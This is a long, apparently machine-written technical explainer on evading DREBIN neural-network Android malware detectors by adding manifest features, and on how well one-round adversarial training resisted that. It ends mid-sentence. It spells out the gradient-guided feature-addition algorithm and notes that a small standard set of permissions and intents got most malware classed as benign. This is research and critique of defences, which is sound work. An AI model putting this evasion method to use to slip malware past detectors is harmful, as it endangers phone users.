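# Adversarial training of Drebin neural networks against feature-addition attacks

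## Detecting Android malware with DREBIN features and a neural network

DREBIN detects malicious Android apps from their files, without running them. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Drebin*, along with a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained neural networks on the same data and got them to classify most of the malware as benign by adding a few features to each malicious app. They also tried several defences, including adversarial training, which means training a detector on attacked samples with their true labels.

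### How an app becomes a vector

An Android app is packaged as a zipped archive called an apk file. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes the two files in this archive that DREBIN uses. The manifest (AndroidManifest.xml) declares the app's parts, such as its screens and background services, along with the permissions and hardware it requests. The file classes.dex holds the compiled code, including calls to operating system functions (API calls) and any network addresses the app might contact. DREBIN collects eight classes of strings from these two files.

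| Feature class | Found in | Distinct features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | 4,513 | telephony hardware |
| Requested permissions | manifest | 3,812 | SEND_SMS |
| App components | manifest | 218,951 | the name of a background service |
| Filtered intents (system and app messages the app listens for) | manifest | 6,379 | BOOT_COMPLETED, sent after a restart |
| Restricted API calls | code | 733 | a call that requires a permission |
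| Used permissions | code | 70 | SEND_SMS, if the code calls a function that needs it |
| Suspicious API calls | code | 315 | getDeviceId() |
| Network addresses | code | 310,447 | a server's hostname |

The feature counts, from Grosse and colleagues, add up to 545,220, slightly less than their stated total of 545,333. Component names and network addresses make up 97% of the features, and most of the addresses occur in only one app, so most features do little to separate malware from other apps.

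Each of the 545,333 strings has a fixed position in a vector. For a given app, a position holds 1 if the string occurs in the app and 0 if it does not. The vector does not record counts, order or context, so code that calls getDeviceId() in fifty places produces the same single 1 as code that calls it in one. An app has 48 features on average, and a malicious app 62. The middle half of all apps have between 23 and 61, and the middle half of malware between 35 and 83, though one benign app has 9,661. The vectors are therefore extremely sparse, with fewer than one position in ten thousand holding a 1 in the average app. An attacker who wants to add features can choose from more than half a million zeros, some 233,000 of them in the manifest.

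The vocabulary is also fixed at training time. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that a string that first appears later has no position in it and so cannot affect the verdict. The current extractor yields nine feature classes, and later work often keeps only about 10,000 strings. On a newer collection of Google Play apps, Herzog and colleagues found that a vocabulary of that size retains a median of 28% of an app's strings. The 2016 networks took the full set of strings as input, except where Grosse and colleagues reduced it as a defence.

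### The apps and their labels

Arp and colleagues gathered their apps between August 2010 and October 2012, most from the Google Play Store and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, websites and malware forums. They sent every app to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with commercial virus scanners, and labelled it malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. They excluded adware as a borderline case, which left 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones.

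TU Berlin, which distributes the data, counts 179 families of malware in it. A family is a group of closely related samples, often the same malicious code repackaged inside different popular apps. Four families, led by FakeInstaller with 925 samples, make up half of the malware. Arp and colleagues trained on a random 66% of the apps, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Most of the malware in the test therefore had relatives in the training data. When they withheld a whole family from training, their detector had difficulty finding it. When they put just ten samples of the family back, average detection rose by more than 25 percent. A high score on a random split therefore mostly shows how well a detector finds new variants of familiar malware.

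### The original detector and its error rates

On unaltered apps, a detector's false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malware it classes as benign, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign apps it flags as malware.

Arp and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a method that learns one weight per feature. To classify an app, the detector adds up the weights of the features present and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold. In FakeInstaller samples, for example, the call sendSMS contributes 1.12 and the permission SEND_SMS contributes 0.84. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign apps. At the threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 93.9% of the malware, a false negative rate of 6.1%.

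### The neural network

Herzog and colleagues, like some other later researchers, call the Grosse network DeepDrebin. It is a feed-forward network, in which information passes from the input through two hidden layers of 200 units each to an output layer, with no loops. Grosse and colleagues chose this form because a DREBIN vector lacks the spatial layout of an image and the sequence of a text, which more specialised networks exploit. They tried one to four hidden layers with 10 to 300 units each, saw no clear trend, and settled on this size as the best compromise.

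In the first layer, each unit adds up its own weights for the features present in the app, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, max(0, *x*), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The second layer does the same with the 200 outputs of the first. The output layer computes two scores, *x*₀ for benign and *x*₁ for malicious, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

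$$F_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_0}+e^{x_1}}, \qquad i \in \{0,1\}$$

The app gets whichever label has the higher probability. The first layer has about 109 million weights, nearly all of the network's total, with 200 for each feature. Herzog and colleagues observe that summing feature weights lets features typical of benign apps offset evidence of malice, in both the network and the linear detector.

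Grosse and colleagues trained their networks by gradient descent for ten epochs, on batches of 1,000 apps. They applied 50% dropout, which zeroes the outputs of half the units in a layer during training to reduce overfitting. They chose these settings from experience and did not search for better ones.

Grosse and colleagues varied the malware ratio, the share of malware in each training batch. Malware makes up only 4.3% of the collection, so a network that labelled every app benign would be 95.7% accurate but detect no malware. At a ratio of 0.3, a batch of 1,000 apps holds 300 malicious apps and 700 benign ones. They kept ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for their defence experiments.

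| Detector | Malware ratio | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues, linear | – | – | 6.1% | 1% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 200 + 200 units | 0.3 | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 200 + 200 units | 0.4 | 96.6% | 8.13% | 3.19% |
| Grosse and colleagues, 200 + 200 units | 0.5 | 95.93% | 6.37% | 3.96% |

More malware in the batches means fewer misses and more false alarms. The network did not match the linear detector on either error rate at any of these ratios, so Grosse and colleagues were a little generous in judging the results comparable to the state of the art. At a ratio of 0.5, the network came close on missed malware but raised about four times as many false alarms, flagging roughly 4,900 of the 123,453 benign apps compared with the linear detector's 1,200. The comparison is also inexact because Arp and colleagues tested on apps they had kept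 out of training, whereas Grosse and colleagues describe splitting their batches into training and validation sets and mention no separate test set.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) rebuilt the network at a ratio of 0.3 and, without any tuning, got 6.29% false negatives and 0.21% false positives. The weaker 2016 results on unmodified apps are probably due more to how those networks were trained than to their architecture.

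### Evasion and adversarial training

All of these rates were measured on apps that nobody had altered to evade the detector. Demontis and colleagues define an evasion attack as one in which the attacker changes malware after training so that the detector classes it as benign, without influencing the training data. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, the feature set and the trained model, including its weights. An attack that relies on knowing the model's structure and weights is a white-box attack. Grosse and colleagues assumed such an attacker, who uses the network's gradients to pick up to 20 manifest features to add to each app. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption gives a detector a harder test because better knowledge lets an attacker succeed with fewer changes.

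Grosse and colleagues used the simplest form of adversarial training, which has a single round. They trained the detector, crafted attacked malware against it once, then trained it a little longer with those samples labelled as malware. The samples target the network as it stood before the extra training, so the procedure doesn't ensure that the updated network withstands a fresh attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already used a more demanding form with image classifiers. They computed new attacked images against the current model throughout training, and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. The error rate on images attacked in the same way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

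Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into one formula, usually called the min-max form. For a training set of *n* examples it comes to:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(w;\; x_i+\delta;\; y_i)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *y*ᵢ is its true label, *w* denotes the network's weights, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The set 𝒮 contains every change δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the highest loss that the attacker can cause with an allowed change. For the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

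For the 2016 attack, 𝒮 would contain every way of adding up to 20 absent manifest features to a malicious app, and would allow no changes to a benign one. If the worst-case loss over that set is small enough, no allowed attack on the app can succeed. But a single app has around 10⁸⁹ such combinations, too many to check, so in practice training uses an attack algorithm to approximate the maximum. The algorithm may miss the worst case, so a network can do well against the attack it trained on and still fail against another that searches the same set differently.

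### Counting the malware that gets through

Grosse and colleagues evaluated both attacks and defences by the misclassification rate (MR), the percentage of malware detected before the attack that the network classes as benign afterwards. The MR excludes malware that the network missed before the attack. Other papers call this measure the evasion rate or the attack success rate.

Someone running the detector cares about everything that slips past. An attacker has no reason to alter malware that already passes, so those samples stay missed, and the total is

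$$\text{total missed} = \mathrm{FNR} + (1-\mathrm{FNR})\times \mathrm{MR}$$

provided both rates refer to the same malware. At a malware ratio of 0.4, the undefended network had a false negative rate of 8.13% and a misclassification rate of 64.01%. The formula gives 0.0813 + 0.9187 × 0.6401, or about 67%. Applied to all 5,560 malicious apps, that is some 450 missed without any attack and another 3,270 lost to it.

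Networks with nearly the same misclassification rate under attack can miss different amounts of malware in total. Grosse and colleagues measured a rate of 69.62% for a network with two layers of 10 units and a ratio of 0.3, and 69.35% for one with two layers of 200 units and a ratio of 0.5. Before any attack, the smaller network already missed 16.37% of the malware and the larger one 6.37%. Including that malware, the smaller network missed about 75% in total and the larger one about 71%.

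The same arithmetic can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious apps and an attack gets 60 of those 90 past it. The misclassification rate is 67%, and 70 apps get through, including the 10 the detector missed without an attack. Now suppose retraining makes the detector also miss 20 of those 60 without an attack, and changes nothing else. It catches 70 apps, and the attack gets 40 of them past it. The misclassification rate drops to 57%, but 70 apps still get through.

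## How the feature-addition attack works and how often it succeeded

The attack behind these misclassification rates comes from image recognition. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) worked out which pixels of a handwritten digit to change to make a network classify it as any other digit they chose. Because their method changes few inputs, they believed it would make attacks much easier in areas like malware, where a program is harder to alter than a picture. Papernot and McDaniel then worked with Grosse to adapt it to DREBIN features.

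### Saliency maps for images

Papernot and colleagues differentiated a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, keeping the weights fixed. Training, by contrast, adjusts the weights while the data stay fixed, using the gradient of the error with respect to each weight. Differentiating with respect to the inputs gives the Jacobian matrix, which they call the forward derivative. Its entry ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*X*ᵢ is the rate at which output *j* changes as input *i* increases. An attacker can compute the matrix layer by layer from the weights and activation functions, using the chain rule, and so needs to know the model but not the training data.

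The first test of the forward derivative used a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The network gave 0.11 for the inputs 1 and 0.37, and 0.95 for 1 and 0.43. The correct answer is 0 in both cases, because the second input rounds to 0. The forward derivative is large in this narrow region and small in most others, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change to the input will have a large effect on the output.

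To move an image into a target class *t*, the attacker wants the output for *t* to rise and the other outputs to fall. Papernot and colleagues gave each pixel a score that combines the two effects, and called the set of scores an adversarial saliency map:

$$S(X,t)[i]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}<0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

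A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Very few single pixels avoid both effects, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs in which one pixel makes up for a small unwanted effect of the other. At each step they set the best pair to full intensity, removed both pixels from the search and recomputed the map. They described the procedure as "a best-first heuristic search without backtracking", meaning that they never undid a step.

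They ran this search on 30,000 digit images, targeting each of the nine other digits in turn, and allowed it to change up to 14.5% of an image's 784 pixels. The altered image was classified as the target digit in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32.

### From pixels to app features

The attacker wants malware to be classified as benign. Grosse and colleagues ignored the opposite direction because an honest developer has no interest in making an app look malicious. Unlike a pixel, which can change by a small amount, a DREBIN feature can only be added by changing a 0 to a 1 in the app's vector.

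With two classes, the saliency map becomes much simpler. The two output probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever raises the benign probability *F*₀ lowers the malicious probability *F*₁ by the same amount. A feature's score is then the square of ∂*F*₀/∂*X*ⱼ where that gradient is positive, and zero elsewhere. The feature with the highest score is the one with the largest positive gradient, and there is no need to search for pairs. Saliency-guided feature addition, as one may call the adapted attack, goes as follows:

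1. Start from the vector of a malicious app.
2. Compute the gradient of *F*₀ with respect to every feature.
3. Among the features that are absent and that the rules permit, pick the one with the largest gradient.
4. If that gradient is not positive, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise set the feature to 1. Stop if the network now classes the app as benign or if the app has received 20 additions. If neither is true, go back to step 2.

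Step 4 of the published pseudocode mistakenly compares the chosen feature's index, rather than its gradient, with zero. An attack implemented exactly as written would never stop early.

Three restrictions protect the malware's function. The attack only adds features, because removing one could disable something the malware needs. It adds only features from the manifest, because changing the code takes more effort and care. Each addition takes a single line in the manifest. *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) makes this last restriction an explicit condition and notes that a single added line of code can change several features at once. The search works on vectors, so it does not establish whether the matching edits produce a working app.

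Attacks on images often limit how much each pixel can change. Here every change is exactly 1, so Grosse and colleagues instead limited the number of changes to 20. They chose 20 so that an app of average size would still have a feature count within the middle half of the collection after the attack. An average malicious app ends up with 82 features, one below the upper limit of the middle half for malware. Compared with all apps, it is slightly above the middle half even before the attack.

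No technical barrier prevents an attacker from adding more than 20 features, since adding another line to a manifest takes almost no effort. Herzog and colleagues tested a different attack, which transplants code from benign apps, and allowed up to 100 insertions per app. Each insertion can add several features.

### A worked example

A network with four permitted features, *a* to *d*, is small enough to follow by hand. Let *g* be its malicious score minus its benign score, *x*₁ − *x*₀, so that it classes an app as malware when *g* is above zero:

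$$g = 0.4 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2-1.5a-0.4b) - 0.9c - 0.5d$$

The ReLU term is a hidden unit that responds to something malicious in the app, which contributes the 1.2. Features *a* and *b* weaken that response. Features *c* and *d* each activate a separate hidden unit that counts towards "benign".

The algorithm uses the gradient of the benign probability, but *g* gives the same ranking. The probability is *F*₀ = 1/(1 + *e*ᵍ), and differentiating it gives

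$$\frac{\partial F_0}{\partial X_j} = -F_0F_1\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial X_j}$$

The factor *F*₀*F*₁ is the same for every feature, so the feature that raises *F*₀ fastest also lowers *g* fastest. For each stage, the table shows the fall in *g* predicted from the gradient for each feature still available.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *g* | Benign probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
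| Original malware | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 6% |
| After adding *a* | – | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 40% |
| After adding *c* | – | 0 | – | 0.5 | −0.5 | 62% |

The attack picks *a* first. Adding it lowers *g* from 2.8 to 0.4, so the network still classifies the app as malware and the attack has to continue. Based on the gradient, *g* should have fallen by 3.0, to −0.2, and the app would have passed as benign. The actual fall is smaller because the ReLU's output stops at zero when the sum inside it drops from 1.2 to −0.3.

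Once the hidden unit is off, adding *b* cannot weaken it further, so *b*'s gradient is zero, although *b* was nearly as useful as *c* at the start. This is why step 2 recomputes the gradient each time. The attack then adds *c*, which brings *g* to −0.5, and stops. It has added two features, and no single feature would have been enough.

Herzog and colleagues found both effects in DeepDrebin under their code-transplanting attacks. In the first, which they call cancellation, added features switch a hidden unit off. The second, accumulation, comes from *c*. Added features drive up units that favor a "benign" classification until these outweigh the remaining malicious evidence.

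A gradient can also rank features in the wrong order. Suppose the malicious part of the app contributed only 0.2 to the hidden unit instead of 1.2. The gradient for *a* would still be 3.0, the highest, but adding *a* would lower *g* by just 0.4, less than half of what *c* achieves. Grosse and colleagues knew that a full step from 0 to 1 can move the input beyond the range where the gradient is accurate. An attacker can avoid this problem by adding each candidate in turn and measuring the result, as the strongest attacker in Herzog and colleagues' tests does. Against DeepDrebin, with some 3,100 candidate pieces of code, that takes about a billion multiplications and additions per step. The gradient ranks all of the roughly 233,700 manifest features in one pass, but occasionally leads to a poor choice.

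### Misclassification rates without a defence

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks, which differed in their layers and in the malware ratio of their training batches. They later used the network with two layers of 200 units for the defences. Its misclassification rates were 63.08%, 64.01% and 69.35% at malware ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The table gives the rates for all seven two-layer shapes they tested at these three ratios, with the average number of added features in brackets.

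| Units per layer | Ratio 0.3 | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 + 200 | 63.08% (14.52) | 64.01% (14.84) | 69.35% (13.47) |
| 200 + 50 | 66.55% (14.99) | 58.31% (15.76) | 62.34% (14.54) |
| 200 + 10 | 50.07% (14.96) | 35.31% (17.79) | 36.62% (17.49) |
| 50 + 200 | 79.25% (11.61) | 69.44% (13.95) | 64.66% (15.16) |
| 50 + 50 | 61.71% (15.37) | 60.02% (14.70) | 40.97% (17.64) |
| 10 + 200 | 75.47% (12.89) | 55.70% (14.84) | 57.19% (14.96) |
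| 10 + 10 | 69.62% (13.15) | 55.88% (16.12) | 84.05% (11.48) |

These seven shapes include those with the lowest and highest success rates in the full set, 35.31% and 84.05%. Grosse and colleagues summarise the rates as about 60% to 80%, apart from corner cases, but 10 of the 35 networks fall outside that range. They also write that the attack succeeded at least 50% of the time, though the rate was below 50% for three of their networks.

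Grosse and colleagues did not say whether the averages in brackets cover all attempts or only successful ones. Papernot and colleagues reported both. The average tends to be high where the success rate is low, as we would expect if it includes failed attempts and most of them used all 20 additions. If every failed attempt did, the successful attacks on the 200 + 200 networks needed only 11 or 12 features on average.

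Grosse and colleagues saw no rule connecting a network's shape to its resistance, but thought that a higher malware ratio generally meant a lower misclassification rate. Their numbers only partly support this. The rate fell between ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 in seven of the eight shapes tested at both, but rose between 0.4 and 0.5 in six of nine. The 200 + 200 network was most vulnerable at a ratio of 0.1, with a misclassification rate of 78.28%, and least vulnerable at 0.3. The 2017 paper repeats the claim even though it covers only this network at ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, where the rate rises.

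The attack's success rate against the network with two layers of 10 units went from 55.88% to 84.05% when only the mix of apps in its training batches changed. This matters for judging any defence, because the rate can move this far when nobody is trying to lower it. Grosse and colleagues give one figure for each configuration and don't report how much it would vary if they trained the same network again, so a difference of a few points between two networks could easily be chance.

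Changing the shape of the network can change the attack's success rate by more than a few points. Shrinking the second layer from 200 units to 10 at a ratio of 0.4 cut the misclassification rate from 64.01% to 35.31%. The smaller network missed more malware before the attack, 10.81% compared with 8.13%, but the total share that evaded detection, including malware missed before the attack, fell from about 67% to 42%. False alarms rose from 3.19% to 5.82% of benign apps. The change was not intended as a defence, and Grosse and colleagues did not investigate why it made the attack less successful.

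All of these rates are well below the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reached on images of digits. Grosse and colleagues expected a drop, given the restrictions. The rates are also hard to compare with that 97%, because the image attack could alter up to 112 of 784 inputs, while the malware attack could alter at most 20 of 545,333.

### The same few features every time

The attack could choose from about 233,700 manifest features, but Grosse and colleagues report in the 2017 paper that it only ever used 89. They give this as 0.0004%. The correct figure is about 0.04%, because 89 divided by 233,700 is about 0.0004 before converting to a percentage.

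About a quarter of the 89 features appeared in more than 1,000 attacked apps each. Against the network with a malware ratio of 0.3, the attack added the intent category intent.category.DEFAULT to 86.4% of the malware. Against the other two networks, it most often added MODIFY_AUDIO_SETTINGS, a permission to change the phone's sound settings, which it gave to 82.7% of the malware at a ratio of 0.4 and 87% at 0.5. Permissions were the most common type of addition overall, followed by intents and activities (an app's screens). The attack added some features against only one network, such as the components BootReceiver at 0.3 and AlarmReceiver at 0.4.

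The attack added at most 20 features to any app, so the list of 89 is only about four and a half times as long as the largest set one app could get. The attack therefore comes close to adding a standard set of features to every app. An attacker who had worked out that set once could probably get a good share of new malware past the same network without computing any gradients.

For the same reason, a collection of attacked apps has little variety. A network trained on it could learn to stop treating the few dozen manifest features that turn up in the malware as signs of a benign app, but it would learn nothing directly about the other 233,600 features. Since the search always takes the top-ranked feature, we can't infer from the number of features it used how many others would have worked.

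### What a failed search leaves open

The misclassification rate is a lower bound on the share of detected malware that could evade the network. Each success produces a vector that the network classifies as benign, but the attack can fail on an app even if a different set of additions would have worked. At a ratio of 0.3, it failed on 36.92% of the malware that the network had detected. For each of those apps, it followed a single path of at most 20 steps and left nearly all other sets of additions untried. At least 63.08% of the detected malware could therefore evade that network with 20 or fewer added manifest features, and the true share could be as high as 100%.

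A second small network shows how the search can miss a set that works. Let

$$g = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1) - 0.3r$$

The hidden unit responds only if features *p* and *q* are both present. If the app has neither, adding just one changes nothing, so both have a gradient of zero. The attack adds *r*, which lowers *g* from 1 to 0.7. None of the remaining features then has a positive gradient for the benign output, so the attack reports failure. But adding *p* and *q* together would lower *g* to −1, and the network would classify the app as benign.

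A linear detector has one fixed weight per feature, so the 20 features that lower the score most are always the best 20 to add. If adding them fails, adding any other set of 20 fails too. This is not guaranteed for a neural network because of its hidden layers.

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks of this kind as searches through a graph. Each point in the graph is a version of the input, and each link is a permitted change with a cost. Most earlier attacks on discrete inputs, including ones adapted from Papernot's, use hill climbing, which keeps only the best version found so far and cannot return to one it passed over. A* search keeps the alternatives and uses a lower bound on the remaining cost, which guarantees that the evasion it returns has the lowest possible cost.

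Kulynych and colleagues compared hill climbing with A* on a detector of automated Twitter accounts. Evading the detector took 2.2 changes on average, and hill climbing found an evasion of the smallest possible size in every case. When they required the detector to be at least 75% confident in the wrong answer, hill climbing's evasions were sometimes larger than the minimum, but never by more than a factor of 1.2. The test used only 41 accounts and a linear detector. The lower limit that A* needs is easy to calculate for a linear model but takes a lot of computation for a neural network, so the result is weak evidence of how many evasions hill climbing misses on DeepDrebin.

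A lower misclassification rate can therefore have two causes. Fewer sets of added features may evade the network, or the same sets may still evade it but the gradients no longer lead the attack to them. Either could explain the 35.31% rate for the 200 + 10 network, and either could also explain a lower rate for any defended network that Grosse and colleagues tested only with this attack.

The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so its samples tend to lie just on the benign side of the boundary, and a small shift of the boundary can be enough to catch them again. Kulynych and colleagues saw something similar when they tested accounts made to evade one detector on four others trained on the same data. Accounts that had only just crossed the first detector's boundary evaded the others 38% to 74% of the time. Accounts that the first detector had classified as human with at least 75%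 confidence evaded them 84% to 100% of the time, but needed 3.9 changes on average instead of 2.2. An attacker who expects DeepDrebin to change could likewise keep adding features after the app is first classified as benign.

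## The 2016-2017 retraining experiment

Grosse and colleagues tested retraining on the networks with two layers of 200 units, at malware ratios of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They credit the method to Szegedy and colleagues, who had proposed it for image classifiers. They hoped training on attacked malware would help the network generalise to apps outside its training data, since a network that generalises well tends to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. The 2017 paper reports the same experiment in nearly the same words but calls the method adversarial training.

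### The procedure

1. Train the network on the original benign and malicious apps.
2. Run the feature-addition attack on it to craft 20, 100 or 250 attacked malware samples.
3. Label these samples as malware, mix them with benign apps at the network's malware ratio, and train for one more epoch on this single batch.
4. Run the attack again, from the beginning, on the retrained network.

At a ratio of 0.3, for example, 100 attacked samples are combined with 233 benign apps for a batch of 333. The smallest batch holds 40 apps (20 attacked samples at a ratio of 0.5) and the largest 833 (250 at 0.3). As Grosse and colleagues describe it, the batch contains no unaltered malware, so nothing in the extra epoch directly preserves the network's ability to detect it.

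Step 4 makes this a harder test than running the retrained network on the old attacked samples, many of which it could detect after only a slight shift in its decision boundary. The attack used the retrained network's gradients, so the result measures how often an attacker who knows the new weights can still evade detection with the same search.

The retraining was much shorter than the original training, which ran for ten epochs with enough batches for every malicious app to appear at least once. Retraining made one pass over a single batch of at most 833 examples. If the software updated the weights once per batch, as is common, retraining took only one step of gradient descent.

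### What one step can change

Suppose the network was trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax output. For a single app, two of the gradients that drive the step are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}=F_1-y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}}=X_j\,e_k$$

Here *y* is 1 for malware and 0 for a benign app, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight from feature *j* to unit *k* of the first layer, and *e*ₖ is the error that reaches that unit from the layers above.

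The second equation gives zero whenever the app lacks feature *j*, so a feature that occurs in none of the batch's apps keeps its first-layer weights unchanged. An average benign app has about 47 features and an attacked one about 76, so a batch of 333 average apps contains at most 18,700 different features, or 3.4% of the vocabulary. The actual number is lower because apps share many features. Even the largest batch would cover less than 9%. Retraining can change the network's response to features absent from the batch only indirectly, through the constants and the weights of the later layers.

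The first equation suggests a less selective effect, in which retraining makes every app look more malicious, whatever its features. An attacked sample that has just crossed the boundary has a malicious probability *F*₁ a little below one half, so with *y* = 1 its gradient for the malicious score is about −0.5. A benign app that the network classifies confidently has an *F*₁ near zero, and so a gradient near zero. If *F*₁ averages 0.45 for the attacked samples and 0.02 for the benign apps, the 100 attacked samples contribute −55 to the sum of the gradients and the 233 benign apps about +5. Gradient descent then raises the constant added to every app's malicious score and lowers the one added to its benign score.

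A shift like this would reduce the attack's success rate and increase the number of features it needs to add. It would also cause more false alarms, and an operator could get much the same result without retraining by lowering the detection threshold. Telling the two apart would require comparing the retrained network with an undefended one set to the same false positive rate. Grosse and colleagues charted the retrained networks' misclassification rate, false negative rate and average number of added features, but not their false positive rate.

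### Results in the nine conditions

The experiment combined three malware ratios with three sample counts, giving nine conditions with one result each. The text of the two papers gives numbers for four of these results and describes the other five in words. The batch sizes in the table can be calculated from the sample counts and ratios.

| Malware ratio | Attacked samples | Apps in batch | Misclassification rate before | Misclassification rate after |
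|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 67 | 73% | lower |
| 0.3 | 100 | 333 | 73% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 250 | 833 | 73% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 50 | – | lower |
| 0.4 | 100 | 250 | – | lower |
| 0.4 | 250 | 625 | – | 79% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 69% | about the same |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 69% | about the same |
| 0.5 | 250 | 500 | 69% | 68% |

The text gives no original rate for the network with a ratio of 0.4, but the table of undefended networks lists it at 64.01%. From that baseline, the result with 250 samples would be a rise of 15 points, much larger than any drop the text quantifies.

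Grosse and colleagues report that retraining lowered the misclassification rate in five of the nine conditions, once by a single point, left it about the same in two, and raised it in two. At a malware ratio of 0.3, according to the numbers in the text, retraining with 100 samples lowered the rate by six points and retraining with 250 raised it by six. They nonetheless describe the overall result as a "consistent reduction" in misclassification rates. They also write in their conclusion that the reduction held across architectures, although they retrained only one architecture, at three malware ratios.

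The phrase does fit the weaker claim that each of the three networks had at least one sample count that lowered its rate. But this would often happen by chance. If each retraining were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, a network would have a 7 in 8 chance of at least one drop in three tries, and all three networks would have one about two times in three. To use retraining this way, a defender would also need to know in advance how many samples to use, and the best number at a ratio of 0.5 was the worst at 0.3 and 0.4.

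The results at 0.3 and 0.4 look more regular than that. In both networks, the rate fell with 20 and 100 samples and rose with 250. If the direction of each change were random, like a coin flip, the two networks would match on all three one time in eight, so this is slight evidence of a real effect. Grosse and colleagues also found that the average number of added features rose in the four conditions where these two networks improved. This adds little evidence if the average includes failed attacks, because more failures would then raise it automatically.

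If the retrained network missed more malware without any attack, that could also offset a lower misclassification rate. Grosse and colleagues list a false negative rate of 9.73% for a ratio of 0.3, and it would have to rise to about 26% to cancel a drop in misclassification from 73% to 67%. At a ratio of 0.5, a much smaller rise in false negatives, from 6.4% to 9.3%, would cancel the drop from 69% to 68%. The papers' text does not discuss how the false negative rates changed.

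### The 73% baseline

The most quoted result of the experiment is the drop from 73% to 67%, but the 73% conflicts with other published figures. In both papers, the table of undefended networks gives 63.08% for this architecture at a ratio of 0.3. Grosse's 2020 doctoral dissertation, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, repeats the 63.08% figure. Before turning to defences, Grosse and colleagues say they will use networks with the same architecture and malware ratios as baselines, and that the attack misleads this architecture about 64% of the time. Their 2016 chart of the retraining results marks the original networks' values with horizontal lines. Neither paper's text explains the ten-point difference.

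If 73% is a typo for 63%, retraining with 100 samples raised the rate by four points, and the experiment's best-known success was a failure. The baseline at a ratio of 0.5 gives this reading some support, since the text's 69% matches the 69.35% in the table, and the other baselines presumably come from the same table.

Grosse and colleagues are unlikely to have mistaken a rise for a fall, since they had the charted results, describe the change as a reduction, and report the same pattern for the network with a ratio of 0.4. They may have retrained a second network that had the same settings but happened to be easier to evade. The six-point drop would then be real for that network, but two networks with identical settings would have differed by ten points before retraining. They may also have measured the two rates on different sets of apps. The wording of the papers is consistent with any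 of these explanations, so the direction of the change at this ratio remains uncertain.

Under every reading, the retrained network's 67% misclassification rate is about four percentage points higher than the 63.08% in the table of undefended networks. By that measure alone, the undefended network is the better choice.

Later writers have repeated the 73% and 67% figures without this background. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives a range of 63% to 69% for undefended networks, depending on the malware ratio, then cites the fall from 73% to 67% as an example of adversarial training's effectiveness, although 73% lies outside that range. The 2017 paper may have encouraged this favourable view. Its introduction contrasts adversarial training with defensive distillation and calls the improvement from distillation often negligible, although distillation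 lowered the rate to 38.5% in one case.

### How much of the change could be chance

Grosse and colleagues report a single result for each condition, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error margins, so one can only estimate how much the rates might vary by chance.

Part of that variation comes from the choice of apps. The papers do not give the number of malicious apps attacked for each rate, but a lower limit can be calculated from Grosse's dissertation. For the undefended network with a ratio of 0.3, she counts the manifest features that the attack added to more than 1,000 apps each. Her counts for the separate feature classes add up to 24, although her printed total is 25. Those 24 features account for at least 24,000 additions. The attack added no more than 20 features per app, so it must have covered at least 1,200 apps. The upper limit is about 5,020, the number of malicious apps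 that the network detected before the attack.

Assume that the tests before and after retraining each used a number of apps in this range, drawn independently. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *N* apps, is

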